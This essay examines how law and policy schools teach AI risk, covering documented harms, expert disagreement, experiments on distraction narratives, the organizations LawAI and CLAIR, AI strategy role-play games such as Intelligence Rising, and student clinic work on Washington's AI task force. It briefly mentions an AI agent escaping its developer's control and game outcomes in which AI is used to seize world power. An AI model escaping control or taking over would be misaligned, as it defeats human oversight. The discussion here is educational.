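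The principle is right, but it is a stronger reason for society to attend to the subject than for a course to give it any particular number of classes. An instructor also has to consider how much students will learn from an extra hour on it. They may learn very little from a fifth essay on whether AI will take over, and would probably learn more from applying SB 53's reporting deadlines or criticizing a developer's evaluation.

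### The case for starting with documented harms

Documented harms give students facts to work with. In *Mobley v. Workday* or a wrongful arrest after a false face match, students can ask what the system did, who knew about it and what a better rule would have changed, and the instructor can show them why an answer is wrong. These skills carry over to less familiar risks. A lawyer who has never worked out who is responsible for a biased hiring tool will hardly be ready to do so for an AI agent that has escaped its developer's control.

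There is also a moral argument for teaching present-day harms, because the people whom AI systems harm now are identifiable and many have little power to get attention. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, cited in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), argue that influential governance agendas can make documented social, economic and environmental harms less visible. A syllabus can do the same, since it affects what future officials regard as a normal AI problem.

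The main weakness of this approach is that past lawsuits are a biased sample of future harms. They leave out injuries that nobody noticed, harms spread too widely for anyone to sue over, and anything that hasn't happened yet. An instructor can partly make up for this by adding near misses and slower social changes.

Some catastrophes may also begin with documented harms. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of AI experts, asked respondents for the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One named the belief that the risk comes from rogue AI rather than from "slow structural harms to society that accumulate". On that view, a class on disinformation also covers catastrophic risk, and the table's division into two columns is partly artificial.

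### The case for teaching the disagreement

Experts don't agree on which AI risks matter most, so students who learn only one answer will be badly prepared for colleagues who hold another. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers asked 272 experts to pick the three risks out of 24 that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. These were the most common choices:

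| Risk | Share of experts who chose it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Power centralization | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

If the experts had chosen at random, each risk would have got 12.5%, and the leading concern got only about twice that. The list also mixes present-day harms with possible catastrophes. The ranking depends on how the question is worded, too. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth among top concerns but twentieth by severity.

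These figures support teaching the disagreement but weigh against presenting it as a contest between fixed camps. An expert who worries about both cyberattacks and disinformation does not fit well with either the safetyists or the skeptics. The labels also carry judgments. Harvard publicized a course on these debates this September under the headline *Are you an AI idealist, alarmist, or skeptic?* (2026), and few people would choose to call themselves alarmists.

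Another objection is false balance, since giving every view equal time misleads students when the evidence favors one. The objection is strong for settled questions, such as whether hiring software can discriminate, but weaker for forecasts about AI, where no accepted method can yet show who is right. Instructors can also ask what would change each side's mind. On SB 53, an accelerationist might accept the law if its costs turned out to be small, a safetyist might want proof that companies' published frameworks change what the companies do, and a skeptic might want one documented case of the harm the law is meant to prevent. Students can then research these three factual questions instead of imitating each side.

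A single elective open to everyone should probably begin by default with documented harms, because students learn how legal rules work by seeing them applied to real facts. Catastrophic risk should then get at least two or three sessions in the middle of the term, after the technical classes and before any reading period. A second course for students who already know the basics, like Harvard's, can concentrate on the disagreement over catastrophic risk and present-day harms.

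### Whether warnings of catastrophe distract people

Many critics of catastrophic-risk teaching make the testable claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from present-day harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) splits this argument into two premises: that the talk has effects such as more hype and investment or a bigger public role for technology executives, and that those effects distract from current harms. Either premise could be false, since the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and more investment doesn't have to mean less work on bias. But executives who oppose regulation in favor of self-regulation could well be a distraction.

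Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect on individuals in three online experiments with 10,800 people. Each group read five news headlines with short introductions on a single topic, either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, except for a control group that read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated the different outcomes.

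In the first experiment, in February 2024, Hoes and Gilardi asked 3,000 Americans what AI was capable of causing. They realized that this question mixed up how likely an outcome was with how bad it would be, so in May they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons about each separately. In June they asked 4,800 Americans all three questions.

Headlines about existential risk made people more worried about it. On a five-point scale, ratings of AI's ability to cause such harm rose by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its ability to cause immediate harms didn't fall, and in the first experiment they rose by 0.18. In every group, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

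One result did suggest that reading about existential risk distracts people from immediate harms. In the May experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the large number of hypotheses, this difference just missed the usual cutoff for statistical significance (p = 0.051). In the larger June experiment, the ratings were 0.11 points higher. The published figures imply a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points for the June result, so a drop as large as the one in May is unlikely, but a small drop is possible.

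This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, but reading headlines online differs from taking a course. Participants read five headlines once and answered soon afterward, whereas a student spends months with a professor who chooses the readings, leads the discussion and gives the grade. The experiments also measured concern, and people can become more concerned about one thing without becoming less concerned about another. But in a course of 13 sessions, an extra session on extinction means one fewer on something else.

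Students also make choices that the experiments didn't measure, such as a paper topic or a summer job. A school that teaches two sections of the same course could learn more by reversing the order of the units in one section and comparing students' paper topics.

The experiments also don't cover institutions, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out that they leave open whether catastrophic-risk narratives affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A law school that hires one AI professor has to make the same kind of choice. Gilardi concluded in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that public debate shouldn't be "either-or", but a newspaper can cover both kinds of risk more easily than a faculty with one position to fill.

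### The two organizations behind much of the teaching

Catastrophic risk became a subject in law schools largely through two organizations that share some scholars. The older is the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), an independent think tank. According to LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*, it began at Harvard Law School in 2019, when Christoph Winter and Eric Martínez met and founded the Legal Priorities Project to identify the legal research that would do the most good. The founders considered subjects such as pandemic preparedness and the design of institutions before deciding that AI was the most important, and later worked only on AI. Frazier thanks the Legal Priorities Project for encouraging and informing the template syllabus.

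LawAI now has separate teams for American law, European law and longer-term research. It influences teaching mainly by training people who might teach. It planned to bring about 90 lawyers, law students and academics to Virginia in July for the *Summer Institute on Law and AI 2026* (2026) and to pay eligible travel costs. Topics included liability, insurance and the regulation of compute. It has also held a two-day *Summer School on Law-Following AI* for early-career scholars, on designing AI agents that reliably obey the law.

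The most direct investment in future professors is LawAI's *Law & AI Academic Fellowship*, new this year. It pays $130,000 a year for two years to people who plan to apply for teaching jobs at American law schools. Aspiring law professors often spend a year or two in a temporary position at a law school, writing the articles they need for a permanent job. The LawAI fellowship is an alternative that doesn't require teaching, so fellows can spend most of their time writing. Any who get tenure-track jobs could then teach for decades.

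The other organization is the Center for Law & AI Risk (CLAIR). In August 2023, more than 20 legal scholars, policy experts and AI safety specialists met at the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco. In March 2024, Arbel and colleagues announced CLAIR as a place for scholars to discuss drafts and exchange ideas, and published a list of research questions sorted by field of law.

Professors can borrow from the list without designing a new course. A constitutional law professor could ask whether the government would owe compensation if it shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. An antitrust class could ask whether competing developers could legally agree to pause development, and a tax class could discuss how to reward safety research. Each discussion takes perhaps half an hour and uses doctrine that students already have to learn. Arbel and colleagues also define AI safety to include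 short-term risks to life, bodily integrity, autonomy and the environment, so their agenda covers more than extinction.

Several of CLAIR's early members have brought the subject to their own schools. Salib teaches the Houston seminar, and Frazier wrote the template. Yonathan Arbel, a co-director of CLAIR, leads an initiative focused on AI safety at the University of Alabama, according to the law school's *AI Legal Studies*. The school has also advertised for its first *AI Risk Governance Fellow*, a one-year position that prepares a junior scholar for the teaching market and is meant to help define a new field. Scholars from the two organizations also write together, as in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include LawAI staff as well as Arbel, Frazier and Salib.

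Their work has begun to appear in more general courses, though the assigned readings are not always about catastrophe. Persily and colleagues assign an article on governing AI agents by Noam Kolt, another early member of CLAIR, and a LawAI working paper on open-source models. Henderson asks students to skim an article by Salib on free speech. None of the readings at George Mason comes from either group. A small network can build a field quickly, but its members tend to read and cite one another, and a few funders can have a lot of influence over it.

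### Teaching or recruiting

Some critics think courses on catastrophic risk exist to recruit students to a cause. The *Washington Post* article was about how elite schools had become fixated on an AI apocalypse, and *Big bang, low bar* quotes its critics as saying the claims "sound closer to a religion than research".

The charge has some basis. One of Frazier's stated goals for the template is to increase the number of early-career professionals who want to work on AI safety, which Frazier calls "field building". Harvard Law School's *Law for Large-Scale AI Risk* (2025) advertised a lunch talk by Arbel and Salib that would include time to discuss careers in AI safety. Around the end of 2023, Arbel, Salib and Frazier were in a group that sought money for a symposium at a leading law review, partly to give AI safety more prestige among legal academics. According to Manifund's *Funding a consortium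 of legal scholars and academics doing AI safety*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety backed the grant, but the platform ran out of money and never paid it.

Professional schools, however, routinely recruit for fields. Environmental law professors hope that some students will become environmental lawyers, and law firms pay for recruiting lunches. An instructor who thinks a problem is serious and neglected will naturally want more people to work on it. But it would be wrong to reward agreement with higher grades or to hide the best arguments on the other side.

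By that standard, the template needs a small change. Half of the memo's points depend on how well the student's proposal responds to the risk and how well the student evaluates the proposal's effectiveness. A student who concludes that a risk is too small or uncertain to justify new rules has no proposal, and so no obvious way to earn those points. Accepting well-argued memos against new rules, as policy schools usually do, would fix this.

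Student clubs are freer to recruit because students don't need a club's approval to graduate and can stop going if they find it one-sided. The Brown AI Safety Team's *BAIST Policy Program Syllabus* (2025) states that the program's goal is to prepare participants for a career in AI safety. Participants meet for two hours a week and do the reading during the meeting, with no homework.

Funding is a harder problem than course goals. LawAI promises its academic fellows strong protections: funders won't choose them or direct their research, they can publish without approval, and they are free to criticize LawAI. But LawAI also selects fellows partly for research interests that match its own, and asks whether their work could address changes "at least as profound as those from the Industrial Revolution". A scholar who thinks AI is a normal technology is therefore less likely to be hired, even though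 fellows are free to argue for that view.

Universities also select for interests when they advertise a post in a particular field, and LawAI's list of topics is broad enough to include labor law, tax and critical legal studies. But a university usually has other professors who disagree with the new hire. A law school that hires a former fellow can get the same protection by having its students also take courses from someone who doesn't share the fellow's views.

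## Simulations and crisis exercises

People who disagree about catastrophic risk often disagree about how governments and companies would behave under pressure. Students can explore that behavior in a tabletop exercise, a facilitated role-play in which teams make decisions as a scenario unfolds. Armies have trained officers with similar games since the 18th century, and many international relations instructors use them too. Exercises on advanced AI are especially hard to design because designers have to guess how the technology will develop when they write the rules.

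### How an exercise runs

Each student gets a role, such as defense minister, and a sheet describing the character's powers and goals, some of which are private. For example, the head of a company's AI lab might want above all to avoid an accident, while the chief executive wants to launch before a competitor does. Teams also have limited resources, such as money, researchers or political influence, so they can't do everything they want.

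Play then proceeds in rounds. Teams negotiate and choose their actions, and the facilitator announces the results. The facilitator also introduces events, such as a leak or an accident, that force teams to change their plans. In the debriefing at the end, students drop their roles and discuss what happened and why.

*Bureaucratic Politics and Decision Making Under Uncertainty in a National Security Crisis* (Biziouras, 2013) describes a 75-minute exercise at the US Naval Academy that shows how injected events work. Students wrote 7 to 10 pages on their characters beforehand, without knowing what the crisis would be. On the day, they learned that China was threatening to blockade Taiwan. They had 20 minutes to decide what their characters would recommend, and the student playing the president had another 15 to choose a response. Just before the president could deliver it to the Chinese ambassador,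 news arrived that an American and a Chinese submarine had collided. The advisers started again, and then learned that the damaged American submarine had surfaced and that Chinese ships had surrounded it.

In the simulated trials at Suffolk, students argue over how existing law applies, but in a crisis exercise they may have little time to look for a law that applies, and there may not be one.

### Intelligence Rising

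The best-documented exercise on advanced AI is the game Intelligence Rising. According to the game's page from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the idea came from a three-person role-play that the researcher Shahar Avin joined in Oxford in 2017. The charity Technology Strategy Roleplay has overseen the game since 2022. Players have included AI doctoral students and people at leading AI companies.

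The first versions of the role-play had very few rules. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) reports on more than 30 events with 3 to 70 participants each. Players chose their own roles and could try anything, including breaking up a technology company or stealing its research. The facilitator decided which actions succeeded, sometimes using random numbers. To allow for surprises, the designers suggested that one action in ten should be something the player thought had only a 10% chance of happening.

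Avin and his co-designers then wrote a more structured version for eight players. The United States and China each had a president and a defense chief, and Alphabet (Google's parent company) and the Chinese company Tencent each had a chief executive and a head of AI research. Each organization had limited AI "talent" and rolled one die for each unit it assigned to a project. A technology tree showed which discoveries teams had to make before they could attempt others. Teams could research openly or in secret. The designers added "world chaos", a measure of global instability, to represent AI's harmful side effects.

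A standard game today has 4 to 12 players and lasts about four hours. Each round represents two years, and a game often covers 10 to 14 years. The teams have changed with the industry, and Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* names OpenAI and DeepSeek among the companies players can run. American elections matter a lot because a new president can abandon what the last one negotiated.

Games typically continue until someone develops radically transformative AI, which CSER defines as AI that could change most important aspects of life in ways that are practically irreversible. Outcomes vary. When one early game ended in 2035, unemployment was 17.1%, a universal basic income kept the population mostly content, and China was preparing to found a small city on Mars. Someone had built an artificial general intelligence, and sources' confidence that it was safe ranged from 25% to 75%.

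In one online game, the United States spent six years negotiating an agreement to stop most research on more capable AI. Alphabet broke the agreement, and China attacked the company's headquarters. The United States retaliated with nuclear weapons, but China still won the AI race and used its AI to set up a world government.

### One round, step by step

Suppose that by 2030 in a game, Alphabet has five units of talent and Tencent has four. A project succeeds if at least one of its dice shows a six. These numbers are invented, but the steps follow the designers' 2020 description.

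1. **Negotiation.** The two presidents fear an accident, so they agree that each company will move two units of talent to safety research. Both chief executives promise to comply.
2. **Private actions.** Alphabet's chief executive doubts that Tencent will keep its promise, and secretly leaves all five units on the company's most advanced project. This raises the chance of a breakthrough from 42% to 60%. Meanwhile, China's defense minister orders spies into Alphabet's lab.
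3. **Public actions.** The American president gives a speech about the agreement, and Alphabet announces a new safety team.
4. **World update.** The facilitator rolls the dice. Alphabet gets its breakthrough, but the spies succeed too, so China finds out about the broken promise. The facilitator also announces that an AI trading system has shut down several banks, and raises world chaos by a point.

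In the next round, China will probably refuse to sign anything and tell Tencent to catch up. The game is structured much like the race payoff table in international relations courses, except that players have to guess one another's payoffs. They learn to put little trust in promises about secret research.

### What happened in 43 games

In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) drew on 43 games, which took almost 200 hours in total between September 2020 and July 2024. They asked three facilitators what tended to happen.

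In the games, technology companies generally ended up in a race. They stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Espionage was common, so cybersecurity could decide who led. Governments and companies formed blocs. International agreements emerged but were fragile, and a government that thought it was losing sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI. An unexpected crisis could change the direction of a game.

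The designers had noticed some of this by 2020. In almost every structured game, players kept pursuing more advanced technology, even when its value was unclear and earlier advances had caused trouble. Usually, all the players did well only if they cooperated on safety. Cooperation was easier when it began early or when an accident had frightened everyone.

These observations are useful for understanding how people play Intelligence Rising, but they're much weaker evidence about what real governments and companies will do. All 43 games shared a designer's view of how AI develops, so they aren't independent tests. If the rules favor a race, nearly every game will contain one. The observations also come from the memories and judgments of three people who knew the game well. Axios therefore went too far in writing that the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition.

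The players also differ from real leaders. When Alphabet broke the agreement in the online game, the American team had about two minutes to react. A president would have intelligence reports, lawyers and probably more time, but would also have to worry about real deaths.

There is some evidence that role-play can help with forecasting. Avin and colleagues cite research by Kesten Green, Andreas Graefe and Scott Armstrong, who found that both experts and novices were bad at predicting decisions in conflicts when they just imagined themselves in the other side's position. Groups that acted out the conflict did much better. But the researchers could check those predictions against decisions people had made, which isn't possible for a contest over technology that doesn't exist yet.

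The study of 43 games also doesn't measure learning. A facilitator can see that a team broke a treaty, but not whether its members understand treaties better afterward.

### When the rules decide the lesson

Several of the patterns that facilitators reported are ones that the rules make likely.

| Rule | Pattern it encourages |
|---|---|
| Talent is for building new technologies and products | Teams keep developing AI |
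| Teams can do research in secret | Players cheat and spy |
| Each of two rival governments has a large AI company at home | Two national blocs form |
| Companies run by the facilitator continue their research | An agreement among the players achieves little |
| Transformative AI can arrive within a few rounds | Every decision seems urgent |

These rules are reasonable. Real companies do keep research secret, and an agreement that left out major developers would have a gap. Every game also needs some assumptions. But a vivid experience can lead students to mistake an assumption for a finding. Those who have watched a treaty collapse may remember the collapse long after they've forgotten the rule about secret research.

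Changing one rule in the 2030 round can remove the incentive to cheat. Suppose inspectors check each company's talent assignments before anyone rolls the dice, and a company caught cheating loses all its dice for the round. If the inspectors catch half of all cheaters, Alphabet's chance of a breakthrough from cheating falls to 30%, compared with 42% if it complies. A chief executive who cares only about the breakthrough should then keep the promise. The same is true at any detection rate above about 30%.

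With that rule, the agreement probably holds and spies have less to find. Students leave believing that arms control works, which is the opposite of what they would learn from the other version of the same scenario. They don't learn from either version whether real inspectors could see what a company's researchers are doing.

The designers' goals also matter, because a game designed to illustrate a danger can't serve as independent evidence of it. One stated purpose of Intelligence Rising is to make radically transformative AI and its risks feel more plausible, especially to policy staff and students. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of its creators, told Axios in 2025 that showing it to people in Washington could help the Trump administration see that some coordination on AI development was necessary. That may well be true, and teachers often choose exercises that illustrate what they believe.

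The game's biggest assumption is that progress will be rapid. Avin and colleagues write that this is "in no way certain" and that they stress the uncertainty in every debriefing. They chose a fast timeline partly because it makes the game more dramatic, and partly because nobody can realistically role-play the politics of 2100.

### Shorter and simpler exercises

A four-hour game is difficult to fit into a course that meets for 90 minutes at a time. A three-hour version of Intelligence Rising exists, but Gruetzemacher said that attempts to make the game shorter hadn't worked. Playing online removes the need for a room, but some players lose interest or answer email.

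CFR Education, the teaching arm of the Council on Foreign Relations, has a much simpler exercise on regulating AI, with no dice, rounds or rival teams. Students play members of the National Security Council, who advise the president on whether to seek an international regime, regulate at the federal level, or limit AI governance. A class needs only the short briefing, which lists the advantages and drawbacks of each option.

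The exercise is good practice in making a recommendation, and it doesn't depend on any forecast about advanced AI. But it has assumptions of its own. No student represents China, so students read that an international agreement would be difficult but don't have to negotiate one. The federal option centers on executive action, which leaves little room to discuss what only Congress can do. Because the options appear as alternatives, a student might not notice that a government could regulate at home while negotiating abroad.

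The University of Glasgow's *Simulating international climate and energy negotiations* describes a climate negotiation game for 80 to 100 undergraduates from two courses. Staff have since adapted the game to AI. Before the session, each student writes a graded briefing paper on the country they will represent. Teams then send delegates to parallel talks to amend a shared text. Teams also meet privately to arrange side deals, and they hold an indicative vote after each round. Staff sometimes interrupt as news anchors. The session usually takes four hours, although a class of 20 to 25 can finish in about two.

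An agreement passes only if every team accepts it. The instructors report that students leave with a much better sense of why collective decisions are hard, but the voting rule nearly guarantees this. Suppose ten teams each have an independent 90% chance of accepting a draft. All ten will accept it only about 35% of the time. If eight votes were enough, the draft would pass 93% of the time. The rule is realistic, since many real negotiations require consensus, but students should know how much of the difficulty comes from it.

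In December 2024, thirty students and staff in Amsterdam played a three-hour "megagame" on AI and ethics. Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences' *Age of Intelligence* describes five teams representing major powers and technology companies, plus roles outside the teams, such as an environmental activist who pressed for sustainable AI. *AGI development role-playing game*, a homemade adaptation of Intelligence Rising, gives the "AI Alignment Community" its own team, with goals, resources and weaknesses. This means someone always argues for safety, whereas in Intelligence Rising that may depend on how the people playing presidents and executives see their roles.

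Newer exercises have narrower or more practical aims. In June, Technology Strategy Roleplay presented one with people from Google DeepMind and a British government research agency. SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge* (2026) describes the exercise, Science 2030, as covering the next five years of AI in scientific research. Its shorter horizon should make its assumptions easier to check. In July, Bath Spa University held a session on simulations that test AI policies and treaties before governments adopt them. *Testing AI Governance Before Deployment* (2026), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, presents the method as filling a gap, because tabletop exercises rehearse operational decisions and not the rules themselves. This seems a little overstated, since players of Intelligence Rising have been testing invented treaties for years. Still, giving a class a real draft policy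 or treaty and asking where it would fail is an excellent idea for a law or policy school.

AI can also play roles in a simulation when a class has too few students. *Professor Enriches Classroom Negotiations Using Artificial Intelligence* (Kelly, 2026) describes a graduate course at Carleton University's school of international affairs in which Anthropic's Claude plays some of the parties to the 1997 landmine treaty. Students in the pilot unanimously said it improved their understanding of the treaty. The same method could let a class of eight negotiate an AI agreement among twenty countries, although a model might portray a foreign government the way Western news reports do.

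### Whether students learn from role-play

Chad Raymond, a political scientist at Salve Regina University in Rhode Island, tested whether students learn from simulations, as most instructors who run them believe. Raymond (2015), in *Outsourcing Learning*, recalls using a Middle East crisis simulation in 2006 that took a lot of time and effort. Students thought it was useful, but their exam scores were not significantly better than those of students who had ordinary lectures and assignments, and they rated the teaching lower. Raymond and Sorensen (2008), in *The Use of a Middle East Crisis Simulation*, describe what appears to be the same exercise, in which 66 undergraduates played cabinet officials from six countries. The exam comparison may have covered a different number of students, and a comparison of groups that size could easily miss a modest benefit.

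Raymond then designed a game about Europe in 1914. Exam scores in 2009, the first year of the game, were no higher than in 2008, when the course had no simulation. They rose in 2011 but remained below the 2008 level. In 2012 and 2013 Raymond switched to Statecraft, a commercial online game in which students run invented countries. Students rated the teaching 20% to 40% higher than in 2008 on three questions, including whether it had helped them learn the material. Final grades didn't differ significantly.

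Those ratings came from only 13 of the 22 students in 2008 and 32 of the 47 in the Statecraft years. Between the two periods, Raymond also changed the books and tests and moved much of the basic material out of class. It's fair to conclude that Statecraft replaced many lectures without visible harm, but not that it improved learning.

Better-controlled research is more encouraging. Over three years, some sections of an introductory international relations course at a large American public university used simulations, while others held debates and discussions. All 244 students had the same instructor, textbook and materials. Those in the simulation sections did better on weekly quizzes and the final exam, and both strong and weak students benefited. The evidence is weaker than it would be if students had been assigned to simulations individually, because whole sections received them. The comparison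 is still demanding, since debates and discussions are also active forms of learning.

In the same experiment, students' ratings of their own engagement and motivation were poor predictors of how well they did. This is a problem for instructors who judge a simulation by how lively the class seems, and for the many evaluations that rely on student feedback, such as Glasgow's and Carleton's.

Simulations may help most with memory. In an experiment at Boston College, Wunische compared a lecture with a 30-minute simulation. Students learned more from the lecture at first, but those who did the simulation retained more over the long term. An instructor who compares the two methods with a test on the last day of a unit could therefore choose the wrong one.

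Another instructor gave students a surprise quiz three months after a simulation in which an Iranian plane approached an Israeli nuclear site. The students did best on the topic taught through simulation and debriefing, and almost as well on one taught through simulation alone. They did worse on two topics taught through discussion, even though one also included a research essay. But each method covered a different topic, so some of the difference may reflect how hard the topics were.

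Some of what instructors hope to teach is difficult to test with a quiz. American University's *Assessing learning outcomes of a role-playing simulation in international environmental politics* reports that students who negotiated over the Nile basin developed a richer and more complex understanding of the dispute. A future diplomat probably needs that understanding more than a list of facts, but it is harder to tell how much of it came from the simulation rather than from the accompanying readings and class discussions.

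On this evidence, a well-run simulation probably teaches international politics at least as well as other active methods. These studies all cover subjects, such as the Middle East or crisis decisions, on which an instructor can tell a good answer from a bad one. Nobody has shown that the benefit carries over to teaching about advanced AI, where players may remember the invented parts just as well as the true ones.

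Intelligence Rising should eventually provide some direct evidence. CSER reports that players fill in surveys before and after the exercise, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues described an evaluation of players as forthcoming, though it doesn't appear to have been released. Its value will depend on what the surveys asked. If players find transformative AI more plausible afterward, that would show that playing the game changes players' minds, which is one of its aims, but not that it teaches them to judge a policy. A better test would have students criticize a draft AI treaty before and after the game, and have experts grade their criticisms alongside those of a group that spent the same four hours on reading and discussion.

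### How instructors can correct for the rules

The readings assigned before an exercise can affect what students learn from it as much as the rules do. Biziouras ran the Taiwan crisis exercise with two sections of the same course. One section had read Graham Allison, who explained government decisions as the outcome of bargaining between agencies. The other had read Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky on errors of judgment under uncertainty. The reading lists were otherwise the same.

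In the debriefing, the Allison section complained about quarrels between departments and recommended more centralized decision-making. The Kahneman and Tversky section had seen similar disagreement but considered it a valuable protection against bias, and mainly wanted more information. The sections already differed before the game. When a survey asked how leaders could avoid mistakes, 25% of the Kahneman and Tversky section chose cooperation with foreign powers, compared with 6.5% of the Allison section. In classes of about 25, a few students can account for that gap, but the contrast in the debriefings is striking. Students who read only about arms races before playing an AI game will probably interpret the game as an arms race.

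Most of the designers' remedies involve the debriefing. After a game, Avin and colleagues reveal whatever was hidden, such as secret research, and ask players to record any disagreement with how the facilitator resolved their actions. This helps because a student who knows about export controls or corporate law may spot an unrealistic result that the facilitator missed. The Glasgow instructors recommend scheduling more time for reflection than seems necessary, since the game can easily run over and leave only a few minutes for discussion.

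Designers can also change the game. Avin and colleagues were exploring versions with slower, less dramatic progress, and acknowledged that their focus on powerful people left out those with little power. Adding a team that plays workers or patients harmed by an AI system would bring present-day harms into a game that otherwise rewards players for thinking about presidents and breakthroughs.

In the free-form games, results depended heavily on what the facilitator believed about the world. Written rules partly remedy this. CSER reports that fixing the roles, resources and research options made the experience more consistent and reduced the expertise that facilitators needed. But any bias in the rules will recur in every game, and less expert facilitators are less likely to notice it. By contrast, the Glasgow game has a "god clause" that lets instructors change anything if play gets out of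 hand. Instructors who use it should explain afterward what they changed and why, or students may mistake the intervention for a fact about diplomacy.

Comparing games played under two sets of rules would show students how the rules affect the outcome more convincingly than a warning would. An instructor with 24 students could run two games of 12 at once, one with secret research and the other with inspections, and compare the results in the debriefing. This requires a second facilitator and a second room. Without them, each student could write down what they expect a different rule to change, and the class could then replay a single round under that rule.

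## Clinics and practicums that produce real policy work

In a clinic, policy lab or capstone, students work for a client who may publish their research, file it with an agency or use it to draft a bill. Their mistakes can therefore have effects outside the classroom, unlike mistakes in a simulation. The students' work usually reaches the client, but it is much harder to show that it changed a law or a rule, even though schools like to present these projects as shaping AI policy.

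### One project from start to finish

In 2024 Washington state created a 19-member task force, run by the attorney general's office, to recommend AI policies. The office asked the University of Washington School of Law's Technology Law and Public Policy Clinic for help, according to the school's *UW Law Students Help Shape Washington's AI Policy*. Jevan Hutson, a professor at the school, supervised the eight clinic students who took part.

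A project begins with intake, when the clinic decides whether to accept it. The supervisor normally checks that the work won't conflict with another client's interests and that students can finish it in time and will learn from it. This client had a firm deadline because the law required a first report by December 31.

The next step is to set the project's scope. The legislature had given the task force a long list of subjects, including training data, racial equity, civil liberties and public education, which was more than eight students could cover. The attorney general's office asked mainly for background research on court decisions about AI regulation and on current lawsuits.

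The students divided up the research and read hundreds of documents. Carter Gale summarized federal, state and some local civil rights laws and how governments enforce them. Zach Kogut built a spreadsheet of state AI bills that had passed, died in committee or been vetoed. Esha Kher worked on how the United States could adopt other countries' approaches. Other students collected examples of harm, such as facial recognition errors that can lead to wrongful arrests.

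A clinic supervisor usually comments on several drafts. Here the client's staff also had final approval, since the attorney general's office published the report. Even so, both reviews missed a mistake in the description of SB 1047, the California frontier AI bill. The report gives two alternative tests: more than 10^26 operations of training compute, or performance similar to state-of-the-art models. The second test resembles one in an early draft of the bill. In place of that test, the version the legislature passed required training to cost more than $100 million. An outsider can't tell whether a student or an official made the mistake, but checking the summary against the final bill would have caught it.

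The last step is to deliver the work, which can mean handing over a memo, filing a document or testifying. The Washington students gave their research to the office, which released the report on December 30, and they continued working for the task force the next year. In a 2024 copyright proceeding on access to old software and video games, two students in Harvard Law School's Cyberlaw Clinic drafted and filed a reply to the opposing side and helped prepare witnesses. Their instructor, Kendra Albert, then testified for the client. Having the instructor testify protects the client, but students miss the chance to answer difficult questions in public.

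### What reached Washington's report

The *Inaugural Report of the Washington State Artificial Intelligence Task Force* (2024) credits the clinic with "invaluable research assistance" in a footnote to Appendix 4, a 14-page survey of AI legislation in the United States and abroad. The students' work is easiest to recognize in this appendix, which, like Kogut's spreadsheet, covers bills that passed, were vetoed or never left committee. The research on lawsuits that the office first asked for is harder to find. The main text cites the wrong appendix for details of other states' laws.

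The report's only recommendation was to extend Washington's ban on AI-generated sexual images of children to images in which the child isn't identifiable. Appendix 4 mentions that some states don't require the child to be identifiable and cites an Alabama law, so the students' research may have helped. But the task force's stated reasons were that fabricated images waste police time and make real victims harder to find. Witnesses had already told the legislature about problems with telling real and fabricated images apart when it passed the ban in early 2024, months before the students began.

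A bill based on the recommendation passed the state senate in 2025 and was still in a house committee that December, according to the Washington State AI Task Force's *Interim Report* (2025). The Washington State Attorney General's Office (2026) reported that by July 2026 lawmakers had enacted, in whole or in part, four of the task force's eleven recommendations, which concerned AI-generated child abuse images, companion chatbots, health insurance decisions and police use of AI. GeekWire's *As Washington state's AI task force winds down* (2026) quotes a speaker who found it meaningful that the successful proposals had narrower applications. The four did not include a much broader proposal to make developers and users of high-risk AI disclose how they manage risk.

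So the law school's headline about students helping to shape the state's AI policy is only partly justified. The students helped officials learn what other governments had done, but there is no public evidence that a student's wording or idea became law.

### Other projects and what became of them

In early 2024, the Cyberlaw Clinic helped two clients, Harvard computer science professors Finale Doshi-Velez and Elena Glassman, submit a comment to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards. The clinic's *Clinic Supports Finale Doshi-Velez, Elena L. Glassman in Submitting AI Comment* (2024) credits one student, Carli Sley, who worked on the comment with the clinic's managing director. The professors wanted NIST to support an open platform where marginalized communities could decide how to measure whether language models represent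 their language and culture well. They also argued that some checking has to happen while a person is using a model for a task, a useful point for anyone writing a law that relies on evaluations before release.

It isn't known whether the comment influenced NIST. The agency had asked for comments to help it carry out President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. So even a comment that NIST fully accepted might have had little lasting effect. The Cyberlaw Clinic also joined Harvard's Election Law Clinic in a comment to the Federal Election Commission on AI in campaign ads. The commission decided in September 2024 not to write a new rule.

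A more recent project had a private client, Open MIC, a nonprofit that works with investors in technology companies. Open MIC's *Investor Brief* (2026) summarizes a longer report on American AI law that Jola Ilori researched and wrote as a student attorney in Georgetown Law's communications and technology clinic. Open MIC published both in June. The authorship is unusually clear, but outsiders can't tell whether any investor has acted on the advice. The brief predicts that any federal AI law would probably set a minimum standard and leave most state laws in place. That is a bold prediction, because the White House had asked Congress to preempt state AI laws a few months earlier.

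Students can also contribute to lawsuits. Temple Law students worked on claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, and those claims were still pending when the parties settled.

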